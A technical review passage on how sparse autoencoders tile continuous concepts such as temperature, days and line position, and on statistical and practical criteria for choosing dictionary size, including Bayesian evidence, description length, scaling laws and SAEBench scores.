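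## Tiling of continuous concepts in activation dictionaries

Most of the concepts in the previous two sections were categories, such as punctuation marks, words and dog breeds. Language models also represent continuous quantities, such as temperature and age. An SAE can't have a latent for every temperature, just as an image dictionary can't have an atom for every angle, and SAEs often tile such ranges too. The contrast between image and activation dictionaries therefore depends partly on whether what they encode is continuous.

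Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied continuous quantities in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations for different temperatures formed a line, with similar temperatures close together. Those for days of the week formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. They then moved the activations along these shapes in small steps. Along the temperature line, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly, so position on the line affects what the model predicts.

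A shape like this is a feature manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a concept varies continuously. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because a single angle specifies a position on it, and embedding dimension 2, because it lies in a plane.

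### Subspace capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent a whole manifold with one small group of latents. Let $M$ be a manifold with embedding dimension $k$. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures $M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} a_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } M$$

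This is subspace capture. The steerable pair of filters does the same for orientation, since two patterns and their weights produce every angle.

Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, it usually needs two latents with opposite directions for each dimension, so $2k$ is a more realistic size for the group.

The alternative is to tile the manifold with latents that are each active on part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling:

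- In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate regions, and one or very few are active at any point.
- In dilution, several latents are active at each point and their regions overlap heavily. The whole manifold takes many more latents than its embedding dimension, and no small group accounts for it.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture occurs if the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span the manifold's subspace, the dictionary reconstructs the manifold accurately, and the cosine similarity between any two latents stays below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a manifold with an embedding dimension of 6. The proof assumes that an ideal search finds the coefficients, as in image coding, instead of an SAE's encoder.

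Large dictionaries are unlikely to meet the similarity condition. A single composed latent such as "blue square" violates it, because its similarity to each of its parts is 0.71. An extra tile between two perpendicular latents also violates it. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries with little splitting or tiling, and it does not guarantee that capture will persist as a dictionary grows.

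### Latents for curves and for positions in a line

The closest parallel to image dictionaries comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early layers contain neurons that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) reports that each of the ten curve neurons in one layer responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Together, the ten neurons span all orientations.

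Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's activations and tested the latents with artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known curve detector neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between those the neurons detect. The latents tiled orientation, as image atoms do, and covered it more completely than the neurons did.

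One neuron in the same layer responded to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that the SAE represented it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. In two further SAEs with stronger L1 penalties, the latent for both orientations was weaker and the single-orientation latents were stronger, which suggests that the combined latent was partly an artifact of the first SAE. Gorton reports examples at one dictionary size per layer, so they show that activation dictionaries can tile orientation but not how the tiling changes with dictionary size.

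A similar case in a language model involves a continuous quantity unrelated to vision. Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text must determine whether the next word will fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and looked for latents whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break.

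A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once, had ten such latents in its dictionary of 10 million. One latent was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two latents were active, and one's activation fell as the other's rose, as on the circle. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

The average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten latents reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

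Ten tiles is few for this curve, since a group of latents that captured a six-dimensional subspace with opposite pairs could need twelve. Tiling therefore doesn't have to take more latents than capture, and the concern about dictionary size applies only if the number of tiles keeps growing.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar latents in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Many were most active at an intermediate position and less active on either side. Among the 20 latents that varied most with position, the peaks covered almost the entire range from 0 to 149 characters. The pattern was less clear for GPT-2, which predicted line breaks correctly less than 20 per cent of the time. So the tiling seems to depend on both the SAE and how well the model has learned the quantity.

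### How many latents a manifold can absorb

The extra latents in a larger dictionary could either tile manifolds already represented more finely or represent new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats this as an allocation problem.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of latents assigned to it, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the resulting loss when the feature is present. With $N$ latents in total, the best SAE minimises

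$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This form assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second.

For a discrete feature that always has strength 1, the loss is 1 with no latent and about $\lambda$ with one latent. A second latent does not reduce the loss further. If all features are discrete, an SAE with $N$ latents should therefore represent the $N$ most common ones, with each added latent representing a new feature.

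Adding latents to a manifold may keep reducing the loss. Suppose that manifold $i$, with $n_i$ latents, contributes $p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ to the total loss, where a small $\beta$ means a slow decline. One more latent then reduces the total loss by approximately $p_i \beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation this reduction is the same for every manifold, since otherwise moving a latent from one to another would lower the total loss, so $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

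Michaud and colleagues also assume that the frequency of features falls as a power of their rank, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Then

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The result depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1:

- If $\beta > \alpha$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ grows without limit as rarer features join it. The common manifolds take a shrinking share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.
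- If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum converges. The most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size. The rarest feature found has about one latent, which puts the number of features found in proportion to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ten most common manifolds take up about 71 per cent of all latents in a very large dictionary. A dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

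A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were discrete, with $\alpha$ at 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

We can reproduce that number by comparing gains. The next tile on the manifold lowers the loss by $\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the discrete feature of rank $i$ lowers it by about $i^{-1.5}$, if we ignore the small penalty for using it. Setting the two equal, with $\beta$ at 0.05, gives this division of the dictionary:

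| Latents in total | Latents on the manifold | Discrete features found | Share of latents that find a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 460 | 540 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 35% |
| 1 million | 890,000 | 110,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 97 million | 2.9 million | 3% |

The SAE with 1,000 latents would show little sign of the problem, so experiments on small dictionaries could miss it. But the calculation extends a single power law over many orders of magnitude, and real manifolds may not follow it over that whole range.

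### Reasons for tiling to stop

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss curves by training SAEs on single artificial manifolds. For SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty trained on points on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents and then levelled off. SAEs trained on hyperspheres (higher-dimensional spheres) could use far more latents. In six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05.

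That decline can't continue indefinitely, because at the penalty weight of 0.1 used in these experiments, even a latent that points exactly at a data point of length 1 leaves a loss of 0.0975. On the circle, the excess over this minimum falls as $n^{-2}$ for an ideal code, so the gain from another tile falls as $n^{-3}$. This corresponds to $\beta = 2$ in the allocation model, and new latents soon reduce the loss more by representing rarer features than by adding tiles.

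The excess loss falls more slowly on manifolds with more dimensions. If a manifold has $m$ intrinsic dimensions, the spacing between tiles shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$ and the excess loss as $n^{-2/m}$. For hyperspheres in six to eight dimensions, the exponent would be between 0.40 and 0.29. The measured exponent is smaller, at 0.05, because it is the slope of the total loss, which includes the part that no tiling can remove. The simulation with 100 million latents may therefore overstate the problem, although even an exponent of 0.4 is below an $\alpha$ of 0.5.

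Michaud and colleagues regard their results on manifolds with varying intensity as the most important evidence. When they repeated the experiments with points whose length ranged from 0.5 to 2 instead of always being 1, the loss levelled off at about $2k$ latents, where $k$ is the embedding dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned opposite pairs of latents that span the subspace, which is subspace capture. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

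The encoder is a likely reason, because a fixed threshold can produce a narrow tile for points of one length but not for points of every length. Suppose a latent's encoder row has length 1 and its threshold is 0.9. The latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction for points of length 1, within 63 degrees for points of length 2, and never for points of length 0.5. Pairs of latents with opposite directions and a threshold of zero work equally well at every length.

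The sparsity penalty still favours tiling when intensity varies, because doubling a point's length doubles the penalty on its ideal code under any dictionary. A more flexible method of choosing coefficients could therefore tile where these SAEs did not. For example, image dictionaries whose coefficients are computed by a search tile orientation, even though edges in photographs vary greatly in contrast. TopK SAEs may also differ from the ones that Michaud and colleagues tested, because TopK selects latents by rank, and the ranking doesn't change with the length of the input.

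Dictionaries for real models show few signs of extreme tiling. If thousands of latents covered a circle or similarly simple curve, each would point in almost the same direction as its neighbour. Michaud and colleagues calculated the similarity of every latent to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but very few were close to 1.

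Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In one SAE that Michaud and colleagues checked, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, so the pairs were not fine tiles. An SAE for InceptionV1 had a larger share of near-identical latents. These could be fine tiles for visual features or duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

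This check detects tiles on curves better than tiles on manifolds with many dimensions. If 10,000 latents covered a hypersphere in eight dimensions, neighbouring latents would have a similarity of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, depending on how evenly they were spread. So a dictionary could contain many such manifolds without having near-duplicate latents.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the concern more directly by comparing dictionaries of three sizes. In all three, the latents covered very similar ranges of the character count, and these ranges widened gradually. They conclude that this tiling is in some sense canonical and that the number of tiles does not keep growing as the dictionary grows. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first tile and so anchors the rest.

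Their explanation would not apply to a circle, which has no ends. They also found some splitting of another kind, in which three latents were active over roughly the same range of counts, but one responded to all line widths, one was more active on long lines, and one was most active close to the end of the line. A larger dictionary may thus divide the tiles of one quantity according to a second quantity, without changing the range of the first that each tile covers.

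### How quickly feature frequencies fall

Whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds also depends on $\alpha$. To estimate it, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency fell as a power of the rank, with an exponent of −0.74 in the SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with about 32,000. They conclude that $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if every latent stood for exactly one feature.

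That reading conflicts with the model's formula, which sets the frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The two measured exponents therefore give $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than either value, which would put both SAEs in the regime where the number of features found keeps pace with the number of latents.

The model also does not cover a negative $\alpha$. If the list of features were endless, their frequencies would add up to infinity, but each input contains only a limited number of features. The power law would therefore have to become steeper at some rank beyond the measured range, and the steeper part would determine how very large dictionaries behave.

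Tiling, the effect under study, may also distort the measurement. It divides one common feature among many latents that are each active less often, which makes latent frequencies more equal than feature frequencies. A shallow slope could therefore result from heavy tiling. Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption and composition also change the frequencies.

They also offer a second estimate that they call highly speculative. If the features are also the units that a language model learns one by one as it grows, the rate at which larger models improve gives $\alpha$ directly. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the published values of 0.07 and 0.34 would make the number of features found grow as $N^{0.98}$ and $N^{0.78}$ respectively. The first is almost proportional to dictionary size, but the second would still leave a growing share of latents on common manifolds.

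### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the different regimes first in artificial data and then in a language model. The artificial data contained 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was a 128-dimensional sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds. The SAEs used TopK and all had 512 latents, but the number of active latents varied from 3 to 25.

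To measure how well latents captured a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues selected the few whose directions best matched the manifold's subspace and switched off the others. They then measured how much of the manifold's variance the remaining activations could explain. The explained variance was highest with about four active latents per data point and lower with fewer or more.

With fewer active latents, the SAEs shattered the manifolds, and unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, several redundant latents were active at each point (dilution). The number of active latents therefore determines the regime even when dictionary size is fixed.

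The highest score doesn't mean that the dictionary captures the manifolds exactly. The 48 manifolds have 126 embedding dimensions in total, an average of 2.6 each, so reconstructing a sum of points from four manifolds exactly takes ten or eleven active latents, and four active latents can only approximate it. The dictionary was large enough for exact reconstruction, because 252 latents would provide an opposite pair for every dimension.

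Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B: a standard SAE with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The layer has 4,096 dimensions, and the SAEs had 8 or 16 times as many latents (32,768 or 65,536). They set a target L0 of 64, 128 or 256, except in the standard SAEs, where they varied the L1 penalty. They tested the SAEs on colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and several other concepts.

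None of the five kinds showed compact capture. As Bhalla and colleagues allowed more latents to contribute, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. The need for opposite pairs of latents could account for a factor of two, but the pattern of activity also suggested dilution. Individual latents reconstructed short, nearly straight, overlapping pieces of a manifold.

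Different latents were most active in the regions of different days of the week. For years, many latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. On a helix that makes one turn per decade, a last-digit latent covers one side of every turn. It is a tile for the position within the decade but not for the year, because it is active at many widely separated years.

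Latents from different SAEs often pointed in different directions, even when they covered the same concept. The SAEs agreed much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the activations on points from one manifold. Each SAE divided the manifold in its own way but preserved the order of positions along it. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found stable tiles, but they compared different sizes of one kind of dictionary, while Bhalla and colleagues also compared different architectures.

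These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of dictionary size. The artificial experiment used a single size. The Llama experiment used two, one twice the size of the other, while its L0 target varied by a factor of 4. The main result is also an average over SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the larger TopK SAE explained slightly less variance than the smaller one (84.8 against 86.1 per cent). A well-trained larger dictionary should do at least as well, so the larger SAEs may have needed more training.

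### Distinguishing a split category from a tiled continuum

A group of narrow latents in a larger dictionary can result from feature splitting, as with the latents for base64 letters and digits, or from tiling. Each new latent may stand for a real subcategory if a category has split, but if the latents tile a continuum, the boundaries between them may be arbitrary, and a researcher needs the whole group to see the concept.

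Similar directions do not reliably show that latents tile the same concept. Split latents can also have similar directions, and latents that capture a manifold together may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. Measures of which latents are active together separated the three concepts best, while cosine similarity failed to separate them.

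One of these measures comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, after controlling for all other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. According to Bhalla and colleagues, capture produces mostly positive couplings, shattering produces mostly negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. By grouping latents by the strength of their couplings, they recovered the latents for temperature, colour and political bias in a BatchTopK SAE without using labels. They also found a group they had not known about, for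 the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

However, the sign of the couplings can't distinguish splitting from tiling. Latents for commas, full stops and question marks exclude each other, as do shattered tiles and the opposite pairs that capture a circle. The arrangement of the couplings is more informative. Tiles on a curve should overlap only with their immediate neighbours, so the latents form a chain or a ring. The subcategories of a split latent have no such order.

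Smooth tuning provides a second test. A researcher can vary the concept in small steps, as Gorton did with curves and Gurnee and colleagues did with line positions, and plot each latent's activation. The expected results are:

| Representation | Latents active together | Response to a gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Captured manifold | Most of the group, except opposite pairs | All latents vary over broad ranges |
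| Tiled continuum | Neighbours | One latent falls as the next rises |
| Split category | Few or none | Activity switches abruptly, or no intermediate inputs exist |

Both tests can mislead. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* (Clarke) found clusters of GPT-2 small latents that were often active together and mapped out interpretable subspaces, but some of these latents acted as parts of a composition. The clusters became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs, so joint activity may be hardest to detect in the large dictionaries where the question matters most.

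Whether tuning looks smooth can also depend on the choice of prompts. The days of the week look like seven separate categories when only their names are listed. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts that included the time of day, and these intermediate cases made the circle visible. Latents that seem to split a category on ordinary text could turn out to tile a continuum when tested on intermediate values.

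## Statistical and practical criteria for choosing a size

A loss made up of squared error and a sparsity penalty does not penalize dictionary size, so splitting and finer tiling can keep lowering the loss as the dictionary grows. An experimenter who wants a definite size has to add another criterion, such as a penalty for each extra element or a test of how useful the elements are.

### Model evidence for image dictionaries

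One option is to treat the sparse code as a statistical model of how image patches arise. The model draws coefficients from a prior distribution with a sharp peak at zero, then sums the weighted atoms and adds noise. The evidence for a dictionary size is the probability the model assigns to the observed patches, averaged over all dictionaries of that size and all sets of coefficients. A model with more atoms can generate more varied patches, so it assigns less probability to any particular set of patches. Adding atoms raises the evidence only if the improvement in fit outweighs this loss.

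Computing the evidence separately for many sizes would take too long. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, started with too many atoms and let the calculation remove the surplus. Their method, automatic relevance determination, gives each atom $d_k$ its own Gaussian prior:

$$p(d_k \mid \gamma_k) = \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma_k^{-1})$$

This prior pulls the atom towards zero, and $\gamma_k$ sets the strength of the pull. The algorithm estimates $\gamma_k$ from the data. If an atom improves the fit, it keeps its length and $\gamma_k$ stays moderate. If it contributes little, it shrinks. This raises the estimate of $\gamma_k$, which shrinks the atom further until it disappears. The number of remaining atoms is the estimated dictionary size.

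Berkes and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. In the simplest test, the data were points in a plane generated from three atoms 60 degrees apart, and the algorithm started with seven atoms. It kept the correct three at every level of sparseness except the highest, where it kept five.

A more realistic test used 9 by 9 pixel patches from photographs, reduced from 81 dimensions to 36. Dictionaries of several sizes were learned from these patches, and each was used to generate artificial patches. Starting from 108 atoms, or 3 times overcomplete, the method recovered the correct size for dictionaries between 0.5 and 2 times overcomplete. It underestimated the size of dictionaries between 2.5 and 3 times overcomplete, and it could not return a size larger than the 108 atoms it started with.

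On the natural patches, 20 runs with different levels of sparseness gave dictionaries of 36 to about 47 atoms, only 1 to 1.3 times overcomplete. A separate, less biased estimate of the evidence kept rising as the prior became sparser. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the best model is very sparse but only modestly overcomplete, and that much larger dictionaries may overfit.

The artificial tests make it unlikely that the method missed a twice-overcomplete dictionary. But they used patches generated by the model, with independent coefficients from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Photographs may not satisfy either assumption. Neighbouring tiles have dependent coefficients, so a model that assumes independence may reject tiles that a better model would keep. Berkes and colleagues also doubted the Student-t prior, because at high sparseness it allows coefficients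 so extreme that they may never occur in real images.

The best size also depends on the amount of data. In a standard large-sample approximation, adding an atom with 36 free numbers is justified if it raises the total log-likelihood by more than $18 \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of patches. With the 3,600 patches in each of their batches, the threshold is 0.04 per patch. With a million patches it would be 0.0002, so more data could justify finer tiles.

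In *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler*, Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge (2012) tested how much the prior affects dictionary size. With a fixed Laplacian prior, the dictionary was barely overcomplete. When they learned a separate prior for each coefficient, as a mixture of ten Gaussians, the dictionary used at least three times as many atoms as dimensions. They fitted both models with the same sampling method, so the choice of prior can account for the difference.

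They then measured the log-likelihood of 10,000 test patches. This measure needs no separate penalty for size, because a dictionary that overfits does worse on new images. For 8 by 8 patches, a complete dictionary scored 1.25 bits per pixel and one twice overcomplete scored 1.36. Dictionaries three and four times overcomplete scored 1.38 and 1.39. There was no sign of overfitting, but most of the gain came from the first doubling.

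Even that result comes from one family of models, those that add up atoms. Theis and colleagues also tested a model that multiplies functions of filter outputs. It benefited more from extra elements, and its score rose from 1.41 bits per pixel at 2 times overcomplete to 1.49 at 4 times.

### The number of neurons in visual cortex

Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, found that the best image models were only modestly overcomplete. The primary visual cortex, by contrast, has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that supplies its input. The researchers therefore concluded that linear sparse coding can't explain why the cortex has so many neurons.

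The cell count doesn't refute the statistical estimate, because many of those neurons may do more than encode still images. Covering both signs of an atom also takes two neurons, but doubling the estimate from 1.3 to 2.6 still leaves the lower cortical figure about 40 times larger.

Bayesian evidence penalizes every atom in the dictionary, however rarely it is active. A brain, by contrast, could benefit from a much larger dictionary if activity uses more of its resources than additional cells do, because finer tiling lowers the L1 norm. Whether brains evolved this way is a biological question, and neuron counts can't establish how many atoms the photographs support statistically.

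### Bits per image

A good model of images can also compress them. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a patch to which the model gives probability $p$, so we can compare dictionaries by the number of bits they need at a given precision. Lewicki and Olshausen did this for 8 by 8 patches at about 7.8 bits of precision per pixel. They estimated the cost once from the model's probabilities and once from the observed distribution of the coefficients:

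| Learned dictionary | Bits per pixel, from probabilities | Bits per pixel, from coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 64 atoms (complete) | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| 128 atoms (2 times overcomplete) | 6.28 | 6.81 |

Doubling the dictionary increased the code length on both measures, by about 100 bits per patch on the first. Lewicki and Olshausen thought this was probably because they had assumed independent coefficients, which becomes less accurate as overcompleteness increases. If two neighbouring atoms are active together, storing their coefficients separately repeats some of the information. Olshausen's codes had a lower L1 norm at 10 times overcompleteness, but they may not be shorter, because the L1 norm doesn't include the bits needed to record which atoms are active.

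Olshausen and Millman (1999), in *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, found that the preferred dictionary size depends on how much error is allowed. They learned the prior from the images and compared dictionaries of 48, 64, 96 and 128 atoms, rounding the coefficients with varying coarseness. The overcomplete dictionaries needed fewer bits only at high signal-to-noise ratios, well above the roughly 14 decibels at which people stop noticing errors. Overcomplete dictionaries might also need fewer bits at lower precision if the code exploited the dependencies between coefficients.

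### Description length for SAEs

The minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) proposed it as an objective way to compare sparse models of different sizes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. Their upper bound on the bits for one activation is

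$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 M)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of each active latent and $\log_2 M$ is the number needed to identify it among $M$ latents. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits of precision, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 dimensions directly at the same precision takes 5,376, although it loses less information than the SAE does.

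Doubling the size of this SAE adds one bit to the description of each active latent, so at the same accuracy it shortens the total description only if L0 falls below about 62.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. An SAE of intermediate width and sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. The widest and sparsest SAE learned latents that resembled whole digits from the data set, and the narrowest learned small fragments.

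Description length can also discourage composed latents. Suppose features A and B each occur in a tenth of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent dictionary always has a lower L0. But if A and B are independent, recording which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three. If A and B occur together in 5 per cent of inputs, recording the three latents takes only 0.859 bits, which makes the three-latent dictionary the better choice.

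This protection depends on how the code records the active latents. In the example of three colours and three shapes, identifying two latents out of six takes 5.2 bits, and identifying one combination out of nine takes 3.2. A code that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape also needs only 3.2 bits with the six latents. The simple formula favours the composites only because it does not account for this regularity.

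A more serious problem arises at extreme sizes. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and calculate a description length of 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, because the 7 bits for strength and 1,999 bits for identity should be added, not multiplied. That is still more than the ordinary SAE needs. But a dictionary could memorise only the 8 billion activations in its training data. Identifying one of them takes 33 bits, which brings the total to 40 with the 7 bits for strength.

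Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary rules out this solution. Storing a separate 768-dimensional direction for every activation adds 5,376 bits per activation, so memorising takes slightly more bits than sending the activations directly. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary because its contribution per activation becomes negligible with enough data. That works for ordinary SAEs, but not if the dictionary grows in proportion to the data. With 98,304 latents and 8 billion activations, for example, the dictionary adds only 0.07 bits per activation.

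Later papers differ on whether to count the dictionary. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats it as shared infrastructure and leaves it out. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a training penalty for each atom equal to its largest coefficient over the data set, so an unused atom adds nothing to it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts both the dictionary and the residual, the part of each activation that the code fails to reconstruct.

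The residual matters when dictionaries differ in accuracy, as the eight GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues do. Suppose their residuals are Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Reducing the squared error by a factor $r$ then saves $384 \log_2 r$ bits at a fixed, fine precision. With 7 bits per active latent, the costs relative to the smallest SAE are as follows:

| Latents | Extra bits for the code | Bits saved on the residual | Net change |
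|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 274 | 284 | −10 |
| 12,288 | 320 | 345 | −25 |
| 24,576 | 342 | 396 | −54 |
| 49,152 | 374 | 449 | −75 |
| 98,304 | 452 | 482 | −30 |

The SAE with 49,152 latents gives the shortest description. But if the residuals effectively occupy only half as many dimensions, the savings halve and the shortest description comes from the SAE with 768 latents. An assumption about noise can therefore change the preferred size by a factor of 64.

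*Structuring Sparsity* used description length to compare architectures at each dictionary size. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, dictionaries whose latents activate in small blocks needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every width tested. The best blocks had two to four dimensions and became smaller as the dictionary widened. This suggests the preferred number of latents also depends on whether the code can treat a small subspace as one unit.

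### Scaling laws for reconstruction

Many SAE researchers have relied on reconstruction error. In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The error is a share of the variance. The first term falls as the SAE grows, and the second is a floor that doesn't depend on $n$. With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the first term by about 11 per cent, and the floor is about 0.20. With 128, the cut is about 14 per cent and the floor is about 0.18.

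Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the first term by the same percentage, so the curve has no bend that could mark a correct size. At a $k$ of 32, halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents from any starting size. Researchers therefore have to decide when the next improvement is too small or takes too much computation. Gao and colleagues also fitted the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computation. This fit selects a size, but that size grows with the compute budget.

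*The Geometric Wall* (2026) extends this work by relating differences between layers to the shapes of their feature manifolds. It describes the floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0. But an SAE with infinitely many latents would have no floor, so the floor is better understood as an extrapolation from trained SAEs.

You also can't tell from smooth improvement what the new latents represent. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the error can keep falling while most new latents tile manifolds that the SAE already represents. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) recommends a width that balances accuracy against keeping latents broad enough to be interesting.

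*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses dictionaries to decompose the matrix that converts a language model's final activations into scores for the next token. In tests on Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the dictionary width at the larger sparsity budget improved reconstruction and preserved the model's top prediction more often, but it also increased the share of latents that were rarely active. The choice of width therefore depends on what the dictionary is for.

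### Benchmark scores at different widths

Direct tests of usefulness don't all favour the same size either. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could identify 61 known properties of text, whether simple word patterns could explain when latents were active, and whether removing a latent affected only a few predictions. Larger SAEs generally did better on all three, but performance on some tests got worse when the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions.

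Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found a less consistent pattern. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model. As size increased, the scores changed in different directions:

- Reconstruction improved. The measure was how well the language model still predicted text when the SAE's output replaced its activations.
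- Automated interpretability also improved. For this test, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where it will be active.
- Absorption got worse for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.
- Spurious correlation removal got worse for most kinds but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs.

The test for spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. The researchers switch off the few latents most closely related to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. If a larger SAE splits gender over more latents, switching off the same number removes less of the bias. Karvonen and colleagues tried switching off more latents, but the larger SAEs still did worse, so the limit on how many latents are switched off can't fully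 explain their lower scores.

All the SAEs saw the same amount of training data, which may have left the larger ones less fully trained. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found problems with the test, spurious correlation removal. Scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and on synthetic data with known features, they were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test switched off many latents. The decline with width is therefore weak evidence that larger SAEs are worse.

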